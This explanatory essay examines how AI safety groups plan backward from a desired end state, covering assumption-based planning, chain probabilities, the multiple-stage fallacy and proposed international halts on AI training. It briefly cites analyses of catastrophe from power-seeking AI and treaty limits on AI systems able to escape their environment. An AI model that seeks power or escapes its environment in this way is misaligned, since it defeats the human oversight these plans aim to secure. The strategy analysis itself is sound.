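# How backward-chained theories of victory fail in AI safety strategy

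## What it means to plan backward from victory

A theory of victory is a desired end state together with an account of how to reach it. The term comes from military strategy. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, researchers and campaigners use it for plans that go all the way from the present to a world where AI no longer threatens human survival. The end state, which some authors call the endgame, must be lasting and one that the planner would accept as a win, but it need not be the best future imaginable.

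Planners often develop a theory of victory by backward chaining. They start at the end state, ask what must be true just before it, then what must be true before that, and continue until they reach something a person can do today. In forward planning, they instead look at the present position and pick actions that improve it, without fixing a detailed end state.

### From a school place to a chip registry

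Suppose it is October and a family wants its daughter to start at a particular public school next September. The school admits children who live in its district on March 1, so the family must move there by that date. To do that, it must buy a house in the district by about January, and it must sell its apartment before it can buy the house. It should therefore call a real estate agent this week.

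Each "so" rests on an intermediate assumption, a claim about the world that must hold for one step of the plan to lead to the next. The family assumes that the apartment will sell in about three months and that the school will keep admitting by address. If the apartment does not sell, the family can rent in the district for a year and keep most of the plan. If the school board switches to a lottery, moving gains them nothing. The admission rule is therefore a load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would force a major change in the plan. The family could also choose signposts, which are observable events or measurements, named in advance, that show an assumption is failing. Two examples are no offer on the apartment by December 1 and a lottery proposal on the school board's agenda. Saving money is a robust action, one that helps under several different plans or futures. The savings will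 be useful whichever school the girl ends up in.

The same procedure leads to real research agendas in AI policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set one out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its researchers consider the current course of AI development unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and they want governance research to focus on humanity's ability to restrict dangerous AI development, up to and including a halt. A halt here means an enforced international stop to AI development beyond a set limit. Some authors also call this a pause, moratorium or ban.

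Other writers supply the middle of the chain. Katzke and Bullock, in a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, hold that a halt needs, at a minimum, strong international institutions with effective control over computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, whom they quote, wants governments to track every GPU sold, the GPU being the type of chip on which developers train large AI systems. Put together, and read backward, the chain looks roughly like this:

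1. In the end state, nobody trains AI systems beyond the agreed limit, and inspectors catch anyone who tries.
2. Just before that, governments that want a halt must have institutions able to enforce one.
3. Before that, those institutions must know where the chips are and what their owners do with them.
4. Before that, someone must have worked out methods of tracking and inspection that rival governments would trust.
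5. So a researcher can start today on chip tracking and verification.

Two of the assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that training the most capable systems will continue to require large numbers of traceable chips. The second is that governments will want to halt. MIRI's researchers want the ability to halt to be ready "if and when" governments want to use it, but chip tracking, the plan's first step, does little to make governments want it.

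### How the term reached AI governance

In 1979 the strategist Colin Gray complained that the United States and its allies had no theory of victory for nuclear war. He asked on what grounds a government could choose a policy for using its weapons if it had no picture of how the war should end. This was an argument for planning backward from the end. *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts, 2020) recounts that it met strong resistance because many people thought that talk of winning a nuclear war was meaningless or dangerous.

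Bartholomees's *Theory of Victory* (2008) calls victory an assessment rather than a fact. Saddam Hussein could claim to have won the 1991 Gulf War because his regime survived it, and the Allied victory of 1918 looked much less decisive some years later. With AI, too, somebody has to judge that an end state has arrived, and they may judge wrongly or too early.

When Kevin Benson, a retired US Army colonel, asked the strategist Eliot Cohen in 2012 what he meant by a theory of victory, Cohen replied, "why do we think this will work?" Benson reported the exchange in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute. He turned Cohen's reply into a sentence for planners to finish, in essence "if we carry out this strategy, we will win because…", and whatever they put after "because" is a list of assumptions.

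Roberts explains why planners should write that list. War colleges teach strategy as the alignment of ends, ways and means, and a planner can align all three without stating why the means should produce the ends. Nobody can test unstated reasoning, and it may not exist. Without it, he writes, a strategy is "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope." Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, applied the idea to a possible war over Taiwan. In War on the Rocks, they describe identifying the conditions under which the enemy would stop fighting, then working out how to bring them about.

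In the military debate, Frank Hoffman, whom Roberts cites, prefers "theory of success" for national strategy, since its purpose is rarely to defeat an adversary. His objection to "victory" applies more strongly to AI, where most plans have no enemy to defeat, but "victory" has become the standard term there too.

By about 2022, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, were asking what the theory of victory was for one cause after another. The post *What's the theory of change/theory of victory* asked this about farmed-animal welfare, which it described as having a lot of work under way but no clearly stated path to ending factory farming. It sketched four toy paths that differ mainly in their assumptions. In one, meat substitutes become cheap and governments then ban factory farming country by country.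 In another, substitutes stay expensive, but people give up meat once they are rich enough and care enough about animals. A related post, *Where are the long-termist theories of victory / impact?*, raised the issue of accountability. People doing near-term work can be judged by its results within their careers, but people working on the far future can't, so they owe others some way of telling when a plan is failing and the effort should go elsewhere.

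In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people and received 107 responses. Rethink Priorities asked each person for their theory of victory, meaning their main high-level plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI with good and lasting results. It also asked for their views on funding 53 narrower goals. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned the survey, and Rethink Priorities released the summary of results only to people who requested it.

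### What a theory of victory has to satisfy

Katzke and Bullock wanted such plans stated openly and proposed criteria for judging them. An end state must be secure, meaning that existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) falls to a negligible level and stays there. It must also keep humanity's options open, so that a safe but dismal future does not become permanent.

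They quantify security as an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. This is less demanding than it sounds. If the risk is the same every year, an expected time to failure of 1,000 years means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and roughly a 10% chance within a century. At 300 years, the chance within a century is about 28%, which few people would call negligible. The figure makes more sense given the other half of their definition, which allows security to last only long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully.

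The strategy for getting there must be plausible, which in their view rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must prescribe action, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. And the whole theory must hold across all plausible scenarios, which differ in such things as when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the preceding post in the same series, justifies this breadth on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions in this field.

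No single chain is likely to meet that last criterion, robustness. Katzke and Bullock accept this and say that a robust theory is probably a set of conditionals, each giving the end state and strategy to pursue in a particular scenario. They do not write out such a set for any of the candidates they later discuss, and they leave out robustness when they restate their criteria at the end of the essay.

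Their candidates are these:

- **A moratorium.** International coordination indefinitely prevents AI development beyond a threshold. Katzke and Bullock think this would give security and keep options open, since humanity could lift it later, but would take an unprecedented level of coordination.
- **An "AI Leviathan".** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces a monopoly on transformative AI. Either the first developer to get there creates it or several do so by agreement, and a mistake in its construction might be impossible to undo.
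- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments and developers use AI to advance defensive technologies, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that defense stays permanently ahead of offense. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

The first two have precedents in 1945 plans for controlling nuclear weapons. The essay's test for the Leviathan compares the wrong probabilities. Katzke and Bullock say that a Leviathan is not worth building if the first such system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. Suppose those chances are 30% and 20%. Under their rule, the Leviathan is not worth building, even though it would work 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. The test should compare the two chances of failure, though even that leaves out how bad each failure would be.

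The plans that organisations now pursue do not match these candidates one for one, but three families stand out. Plans in the first family either end in a halt to AI development or use one as a step towards something else. Those that use a halt as a step need an exit condition, which is a stated test for ending a halt or another temporary arrangement. Some organisations prefer pacing, which means slowing AI development without stopping it. Plans in the second family aim for a safe handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do safety research, or make larger decisions, without checking each result. In the third, a careful developer stays ahead of less careful rivals and uses the lead to make the outcome safe. Defensive acceleration is not treated as a separate family here; Katzke and Bullock thought it might work better as a complement to another plan.

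### The case for planning this way

Backward chaining is good at exposing work that doesn't lead to the goal, even when that work is competent and popular. In *Pathways to victory*, Animal Ask's researchers found that welfare reforms for farmed animals had made strong, tangible progress and remained a good option for now, but might run into difficulty at later stages. An advocate who looked only at recent results would have no reason to expect that difficulty. A group can also have a theory of victory without publishing one. A commenter on *Visionary pragmatism*, a forum post about animal advocacy, said that the nonprofits they spoke to usually tied their current campaigns to a longer-term plan for ending factory farming.

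The method also replaces a list of dangers with one goal. Katzke and Bullock compare AI governance to a chess opening. A beginner can study every trap separately, or can learn one sound arrangement of pieces and use it in most games. Policies aimed at separate dangers may interfere with one another, and an advocate who works through them one at a time may not notice. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the rules of chess don't change during a game, and some critics doubt that backward planning suits AI at all. Still, having to describe one coherent future is useful. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, which sketches one such future, says the exercise is valuable because the sketch has to fit the writer's best guess of how the world works and deal honestly with the ways it could fail.

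Writing plans out also reveals conflicts between organisations. A developer that plans to stay ahead needs more chips and faster research, while a group working toward a halt needs slower research and tighter control of the same chips. Both would say they work on AI safety, and their disagreement becomes obvious only when each states the outcome it is aiming for. Other conflicts are less visible. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions and finds that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve an international balance of power.

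### Similar methods with different purposes

Forum posts often use "theory of change" and "theory of victory" interchangeably, but "theory of change" is the broader term. It covers any account of how an activity leads to a result someone cares about. A think tank's theory of change can be sound even if it runs only from briefings to better-informed officials to a better law. A theory of victory has to continue until the problem is solved. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a theory of victory is one part of a "strategic approach", along with shared assumptions about the challenge, a reading of history, and intermediate goals that lead to near-term actions.

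Backcasting began in energy policy after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when Amory Lovins and others studied "soft" energy paths. John Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed it as a method of policy analysis in which analysts set policy goals and then determine how a country could meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) extended it to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. The steps are nearly those of backward chaining, but according to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy's *Integrated Backcasting*, the early studies used them to analyse the feasibility of a future that experts had called desirable. Finding that the future was not feasible was a useful result. An organisation with a theory of victory has usually already committed itself to the end state and has staff working toward it, so it would find that result harder to accept.

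Backward chaining differs from backward induction, a similarly named method in game theory. In backward induction, the analyst starts with a complete tree of possible moves and each player's payoffs, finds the best choice at the last decision, and works back one decision at a time. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause, and A decides first. If B would gain by continuing while A pauses, an analyst using backward induction concludes that pausing would let B overtake A. An analyst using backward chaining starts instead from the outcome in which both have paused, asks what would have to be true for B to prefer it, and tries to make that true, perhaps through inspections and penalties. Backward chaining thus tries to change the payoffs that backward induction takes as given. But it produces only a single path, with no instructions for anyone who ends up off it,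 whereas backward induction gives a best move at every point in the tree, including points the players never expected to reach.

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 followed a path of this kind. *Reason for Victory* (2025), an article on military education, lists some of the beliefs behind it, including that larger militaries usually defeat smaller ones, that a divided Ukraine would not resist effectively, and that Russian-speaking Ukrainians would quickly side with Russia. Ukraine did resist, and by then Russian troops were already across the border, carrying out the early steps of a plan whose later steps no longer followed. AI planners could be in a similar position with far less warning. For example, a group might spend years on chip tracking before developers find a way to train dangerous systems without large stocks of chips. The group's end state would be as desirable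 as before, and its staff would still know how to do their jobs, but their work might no longer lead to that end state.

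## Writing out the assumptions and estimating whether the chain holds

A group working on chip tracking can learn in advance which failed assumption would make its plan fail, but only if it has written the plan out in full. The group describes the end state precisely enough that an observer could tell whether the world has reached it, lists the steps that lead there, and writes down the assumption behind each link between steps. It then marks which assumptions are load-bearing, meaning the plan would fail without them, and which are vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers.

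### Finding the assumptions

"AI no longer threatens humanity" is a poor statement of an end state because two reasonable observers of the same world could disagree about whether it had arrived. The halt plan's end state, a training limit that inspectors enforce, is easier to check, but its statement still needs to include a figure for the limit, a body that reports on compliance, and the number of years for which that body must report no violations.

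Planners can write out their assumptions using a method that RAND, an American research institute, devised while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that an organisation's plans or operations depend on. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the claim is true, so a planner who is certain that governments will want a halt has to write that down, just like a planner who doubts it.

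They advise planners to look for choices. An army's promise to produce the best soldiers reveals nothing about its assumptions, since no army would choose otherwise. A decision to stress attack over defense is more useful, because the army could have chosen defense, and the planner can ask what about the future world would make attack the right choice. Likewise, an AI safety group will learn little about its assumptions from its promise to do rigorous research, and more from asking why it works on chip tracking and not on public opinion.

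Unstated assumptions take longer to find. The RAND team read the Army's documents, interviewed the people who had written them, and noted where the plan depended on something but had no fallback. In a draft concept for future warfare, they found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. They printed nine as examples and judged that only the unstated ones among them were arguably important.

"Important" here means what Dewar later called load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and it spent a great deal preparing to do so. But that assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it had to fight a conflict alone. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and the whole concept depended on them.

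Planners judge how vulnerable an assumption is by setting a time horizon and asking what could plausibly happen within it, not just what they expect to happen. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An invasion, a European request to leave, or a change in American opinion could have ended that presence. The disappearance of the Soviet threat ended it instead, and Dewar and colleagues say planners would not have picked that as the most likely cause.

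To stop experts from extrapolating current trends, the team asked 16 people at RAND to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant, and the team compared these with the list of assumptions. AI planners could run the same exercise over a shorter imagined period.

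Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) illustrates the method with a dinner date. The diner who books a table on the patio worries about the weather and the traffic but never thinks to ask whether the guest eats seafood, which is all the restaurant serves well. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because a fresh reader often supplies the one that seemed too obvious to write down. He also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. For example, a manufacturer that responds to a rival by rebuilding its factories in a novel way may now need interest rates to stay stable for three years, which did not matter to it before.

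The table below does this for the halt plan.

| Link in the plan | Assumption it needs | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| From research today to trusted methods | Rival governments will trust inspection methods that outsiders helped design | Governments develop their own methods, perhaps using the research as advice |
| From trusted methods to knowing where the chips are | Owners cannot hide a dangerous number of chips | Inspectors need other kinds of evidence |
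| From knowing where the chips are to being able to enforce a halt | Training the most capable systems still takes many traceable chips | Tracking chips no longer makes a halt enforceable |
| From being able to halt to halting | Governments want to halt | The tools exist and nobody uses them |

The plan fails if either of the last two assumptions is false. If one of the first two is false, the plan seems fixable, although a large enough hidden stock of chips would be just as damaging. A fresh reader might also point out that the table omits the assumption that governments will still want the halt after it has begun.

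For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the full method then adds signposts, actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and actions that prepare for its failure. The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two important assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. But these are the developers' own anecdotes, and the 1993 report acknowledges that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term. It also says that the method suits mature plans, because a tentative plan with no budget hides the trade-offs that reveal assumptions. Many theories of victory for AI are tentative and have no budget, so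 they would need more detail first.

### Questions for policy proposals

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied a similar idea to AI policy. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, ask three questions of a proposal:

1. Which risks are important to reduce, and who should have primary oversight of the most capable AI systems?
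2. Who receives tasks under the proposal, and are they able to carry them out?
3. Would the proposed tools actually achieve the proposal's objectives?

They applied these to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of how it handles extreme risks, a framework from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, an academic paper on regulating frontier AI, a framework from four US senators, and California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed.

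The proposals agreed most about processes. All five assumed that developers, users and government would need to share information, and all five relied on safety or risk-management standards. Four assumed that government had enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards. Four also assumed that there were outside auditors able to examine AI systems, although earlier research had found that auditors often lacked independence or worked to poorly drafted standards. The proposals agreed less about which techniques reduce risk. Two or three, not always the same ones, relied on preventing model theft, watermarking AI output or monitoring the use of computing power. A few assumptions appeared in only one proposal. For example, only SB 1047 assumed that a developer could completely shut down its model.

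Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on the shared assumptions, since this helps several proposals at once and leaves later choices open. That seems right, but the failure of a shared assumption also weakens several proposals at once. If competent auditors fail to appear, four of the five proposals lose a component, and a government that adopted two of those four for safety would be less protected than it thought.

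The CSET researchers left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. It is therefore unclear whether the proposals relied on capable auditors who already existed or on ones expected to emerge later. In a backward chain this gap would be serious, since auditors who arrive two years after the step that needs them can't help the plan. Anyone adapting the three questions to a theory of victory should add a fourth: by when must each assumption be true?

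In their appendix, they note that assumptions depend on one another. For instance, the view that government should oversee frontier AI assumes that government has the resources to do so. But they examine the assumptions mostly one at a time and say that a joint analysis is beyond their scope. Putting probabilities on the links in the chain is a rough way to attempt that analysis.

### The arithmetic of a chain

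A plan that needs several things to happen succeeds only if the first happens, then the second happens given the first, then the third given the first two, and so on. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

If a plan has six steps, each with a 0.8 probability of working, the product is 0.26, so the plan can fail about three times in four even though each step would probably work. Halving the probability of any one step, to 0.4, halves the product to 0.13. Planners can use the same arithmetic to decide where to put effort. Raising that weak step back to 0.8 doubles the plan's chance of success, whereas making one of the 0.8 steps certain raises it by only a quarter.

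The figure of 0.26 treats each step as equally likely whatever happened before it. In practice, the steps often share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading governments take the danger seriously, and that every step holds with probability 0.95 if they do and 0.65 if they don't. Each step still has an average probability of 0.8, but the chain now succeeds 74% of the time in the good case and 8% in the bad one, which averages to about 0.41.

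The improvement comes from the later steps, because each success is evidence that governments are taking the danger seriously. The probability of the next step therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.83, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and finally 0.91. A planner who assigned 0.8 to all six steps would have understated the plan's chances by more than a third.

A backup plan adds less when it shares a common cause with the first plan. A second route to the same end state, also with six steps and equally dependent on the governments' attitude, would raise the chance of success by only 0.13, because the two routes tend to succeed together. If all the steps were independent, it would add 0.19. The backup is also less likely to work when the first route has failed, which is when the planner needs it. If the first route fails at its first step, the governments probably don't take the danger seriously, and the second route's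 chance of success falls from 0.41 to 0.16.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust such calculations altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticized a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied that Trump's chance was now 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

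Yudkowsky found three errors in this kind of reasoning. First, people estimate the probability of a late stage from what they believe today, when they should imagine what they would believe after all the earlier stages had surprised them by succeeding. He thinks this is hard even for people who know they should do it. Second, people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can drive the product toward zero. Third, people forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* adds the example of Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

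The dispute reached AI through a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In April 2021 he split the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and estimated its probability at about 5%. Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Soares's own quick estimates gave 77% for a three-premise version and then 69% for the six-premise version, although his opinion of the danger had not changed in between.

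The same bias that makes catastrophe look too unlikely in Carlsmith's chain makes victory look too unlikely in a theory of victory, because that chain ends in success. Soares argued that a fair comparison sets a step-by-step account of catastrophe against a step-by-step account of survival. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. A defender of any theory of victory should raise the same objection when a critic multiplies its steps.

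Carlsmith also defended splitting claims up, because some claims do need many separate things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He handles shared causes by making them premises. If Trump's skill as a campaigner drove every stage, a forecaster should ask about that skill first. In the invented example above, this means estimating how likely governments are to take the danger seriously, then estimating the chain once assuming they do and once assuming they don't.

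A later exercise suggests how large the effect is. The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, to review the same six premises. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that their overall figure for all six being true was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for each premise gives about 0.2%. This fivefold gap fits Yudkowsky's complaint, but it isn't clean evidence, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products, and nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth.

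Yudkowsky had called the software engineer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and said so in a footnote. He granted that this is hard to do well, but thought that listing steps counters the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. He also noted that businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the shares that pass each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. The comparison helps AI planners only a little, because a business can measure each share on thousands of visitors, while the steps in a plan for a halt have never happened and may happen only once.

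The fallacy charge is correct when a critic has estimated each step as it looks today, treated a step as necessary when others could replace it, or given every step a probability near 50%. It doesn't apply if all the steps are necessary and the estimates already take the earlier successes into account. One way to check is to merge some steps, estimate again, and compare the result with a direct guess at the whole plan's chance of success. If the answers differ a lot, the estimate depends more on how the plan was divided into steps than on the plan itself. Adding routes that a critic left out raises the estimated chance of reaching the end state, but if a group's work matters on only one route, it doesn't raise the chance that the group's work will matter.

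Planners can also make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone who lists many ways to succeed, and slightly overestimates each, can make success look nearly certain. For instance, if ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure is 3% each, the chance is 26%. People rarely do this calculation explicitly and are more likely to just say that there are many paths to a good outcome.

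### How many steps could have come before

The number of other routes depends on how many conditions could come just before each step. If each step has two possible predecessors, a planner who goes back six steps has 64 chains to consider. With ten predecessors at each step, there are a million. Nobody compares a million chains, so the planner picks one that looks natural and may later forget that it was a choice. Japan's navy did something like this before the Second World War when it prepared for a single decisive battle.

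Chess players run into both cases. With a king and rook against a lone king, a player can work back from checkmate because there are few pieces and few ways for the game to end. In the opening, nobody works back from a chosen final position, because there are far too many possible positions and checkmates. Players instead try to gain material and put their pieces on good squares, which helps in most endings.

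A political goal can have one possible predecessor at one step and many at the step before. The US defense budget can be cut in essentially one way, which is for Congress to pass a smaller budget and the president to sign it. But there are many ways to get a majority to vote for that budget. The same is true of the halt plan. Inspectors can learn where chips are through sales records, site visits or devices in the chips themselves, and a researcher can study all three. A decision to halt could follow from a treaty, from a deal between the United States and China, or from an accident that frightens governments into acting separately, and each of these calls for different work today. Backward chaining is therefore much more useful for designing inspections than for planning the politics, which is probably one reason plans of this kind tend to be more detailed about chips than about persuasion.

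Planners can cut the number of chains by grouping similar predecessors, as long as everything in a group calls for the same preparation. They can also work from both ends, as computer scientists do when searching for a path between two points. With ten options at each of six steps, searching three steps forward and three steps back means checking about 2,000 partial chains instead of a million complete ones. A planner would work back from the end state only as far as a condition that several routes need, then ask which present actions make that condition more likely. This method fails if the backward search stops at something vague, such as "better international relations", because no one can tell when the forward search has reached it.

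### Chains written to fit an action

When many earlier steps could lead to the same goal, a planner can easily choose the one that calls for what the organisation already does. Writers on rationality forums call this fake backchaining. The planner picks the action first, reasons forward to some benefit, and then presents the result as if the goal had come first. Suppose a team that studies the inner workings of AI models writes that a safe future requires developers to release only safe systems, that developers must therefore be able to tell which systems are safe, and that they therefore need the team's tools. Each step sounds like backward reasoning, but developers may release a system that fails the test, and the team never asked what else would let them tell which systems are safe.

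In a less deliberate version, the planner does start from the goal but avoids examining an awkward link. For example, a person without a car might plan to get ice cream by driving to the store. If a friend points out the problem and mentions that the store delivers, an honest but careless planner is pleased. Someone whose real purpose was to justify the drive gets annoyed, or agrees and changes nothing. These reactions aren't conclusive evidence of motive, since the friend's advice could be bad.

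The team can also apply the RAND test for important assumptions by negating the assumptions under its chain one at a time and asking whether it would then act differently. If the answer is always no, the action doesn't rest on the chain. The action may be robust, in which case the team should be able to name other plans that it serves. If the team can't name any, it probably wrote the chain after choosing the action. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends asking whose interests an assumption serves. A team should ask this especially carefully about any assumption that makes its own expertise indispensable.

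Choosing the action first is not itself a mistake. A funder may suggest a promising project, and the team may reason forward only as far as "this would make safety researchers more effective". If the team says so, everyone knows how little the case for the project depends on a larger plan. A researcher who follows their curiosity will also keep learning things that could later correct a plan. Inventing a chain to justify the action is worse than either, because it makes the choice look more carefully reasoned than it was and gives the author a reason to resist correction.

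### Checking that the end state lasts

Even a sound chain may lead to an end state that isn't really a victory. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland compared AI futures to board games, in which good players look for positions that make the rest of the game fairly safe. He argued that asking only how a catastrophe might occur prompts people to think about whether one particular AI system takes over, while asking what a secure position would look like reminds them that every developer, including those that don't exist yet, has to be prevented from deploying such a system. Carlsmith objected that estimating the odds of a very good future brings in many other matters, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that this made the job harder but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

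The yearly risk that remains in the end state is a rough measure of its stability. A constant 1% yearly risk compounds to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though an observer who checked after a decade would most likely find nothing wrong.

For an arrangement that lasts only ten years, the same yearly risk adds up to slightly under 10%, which a planner might accept if the alternative were worse. The safety case for a temporary halt therefore depends partly on its length. For a permanent end state, the yearly risk must either be tiny from the start or keep falling. If it begins at 1% and halves every decade, the total levels off at about 18%, with more than half of that falling in the first ten years. Whatever keeps the risk falling, such as better defenses or stronger institutions, is then another link in the chain, and its assumption needs to be written out too.

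## Testing plans that end in an international halt

The halt plan in the earlier examples is a simplified version of two published ones. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), released *A Narrow Path* in 2024. MIRI, which worked mainly on technical research before it came to favour a halt, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty has fifteen articles, and the paper gives historical precedents for them.

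Both plans use the halt to buy time for learning how to build very capable AI safely, so both need an exit condition.

### The two plans

In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, countries pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, scientists use the time to work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a treaty banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power.

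MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China, which form an Executive Council and bring in as many other countries as they can. Each has a veto. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | *A Narrow Path* | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
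|---|---|---|
| Limits | No AIs that improve other AIs or can escape their environment; licences for models above a compute threshold | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP; no further training of existing models above 10²³; inspectors must approve runs above 10²² |
| Verification | Reports from cloud providers; controls built into chips | A register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s; inspectors on site; interviews with researchers; asylum for whistleblowers |
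| Enforcement | National regulators can stop training runs and revoke licences | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Duration | At least 20 years | Unlimited, with 12 months' notice to withdraw |
| Exit | A mature science of controllable AI | Suggested conditions in the accompanying text, none in the articles |

Like the simplified version, both plans need governments that want a halt, inspectors who can find the chips, and AI that still takes a lot of computing power to train. They also need the United States and China to agree, other countries to stay within the limits, and the halt to last until its exit condition is met.

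### Political will

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. Events in 2026 give this belief some support, but less than the plan needs.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) also covers appeals to the United Nations by technology executives, some of whom now favour pacing. A permanent ban differs from the end state MIRI proposes. People who want a halt that can eventually end could support the bill as a first step, but they would have to persuade a later Congress to repeal it.

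In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But many strong AI laws would fall short of a halt. Any bill needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and a treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it. The election therefore did more for ControlAI's first step, national laws, than for an agreement with China.

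The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than most leaders in describing the danger. On November 30 he warned that AI might soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will promote during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it does not include a limit on training.

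Burnham's proposal is evidence against the belief that leaders who understand the danger will want a halt, because he describes a danger much like the one MIRI fears and asks for far less than a halt. MIRI's researchers could reply that his compact resembles the first stage of their own route, in which the United States and China issue joint declarations and share limited information long before any restrictions begin. That reply is reasonable, but every stage after transparency requires governments to give something up, and Burnham's proposal doesn't show that they would.

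Burnham's preferred order is also awkward for ControlAI. In its *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual countries legislate first and then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). If governments wait for a treaty before they legislate, and campaigners need national laws before they can get a treaty, neither will happen.

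### An agreement between rivals

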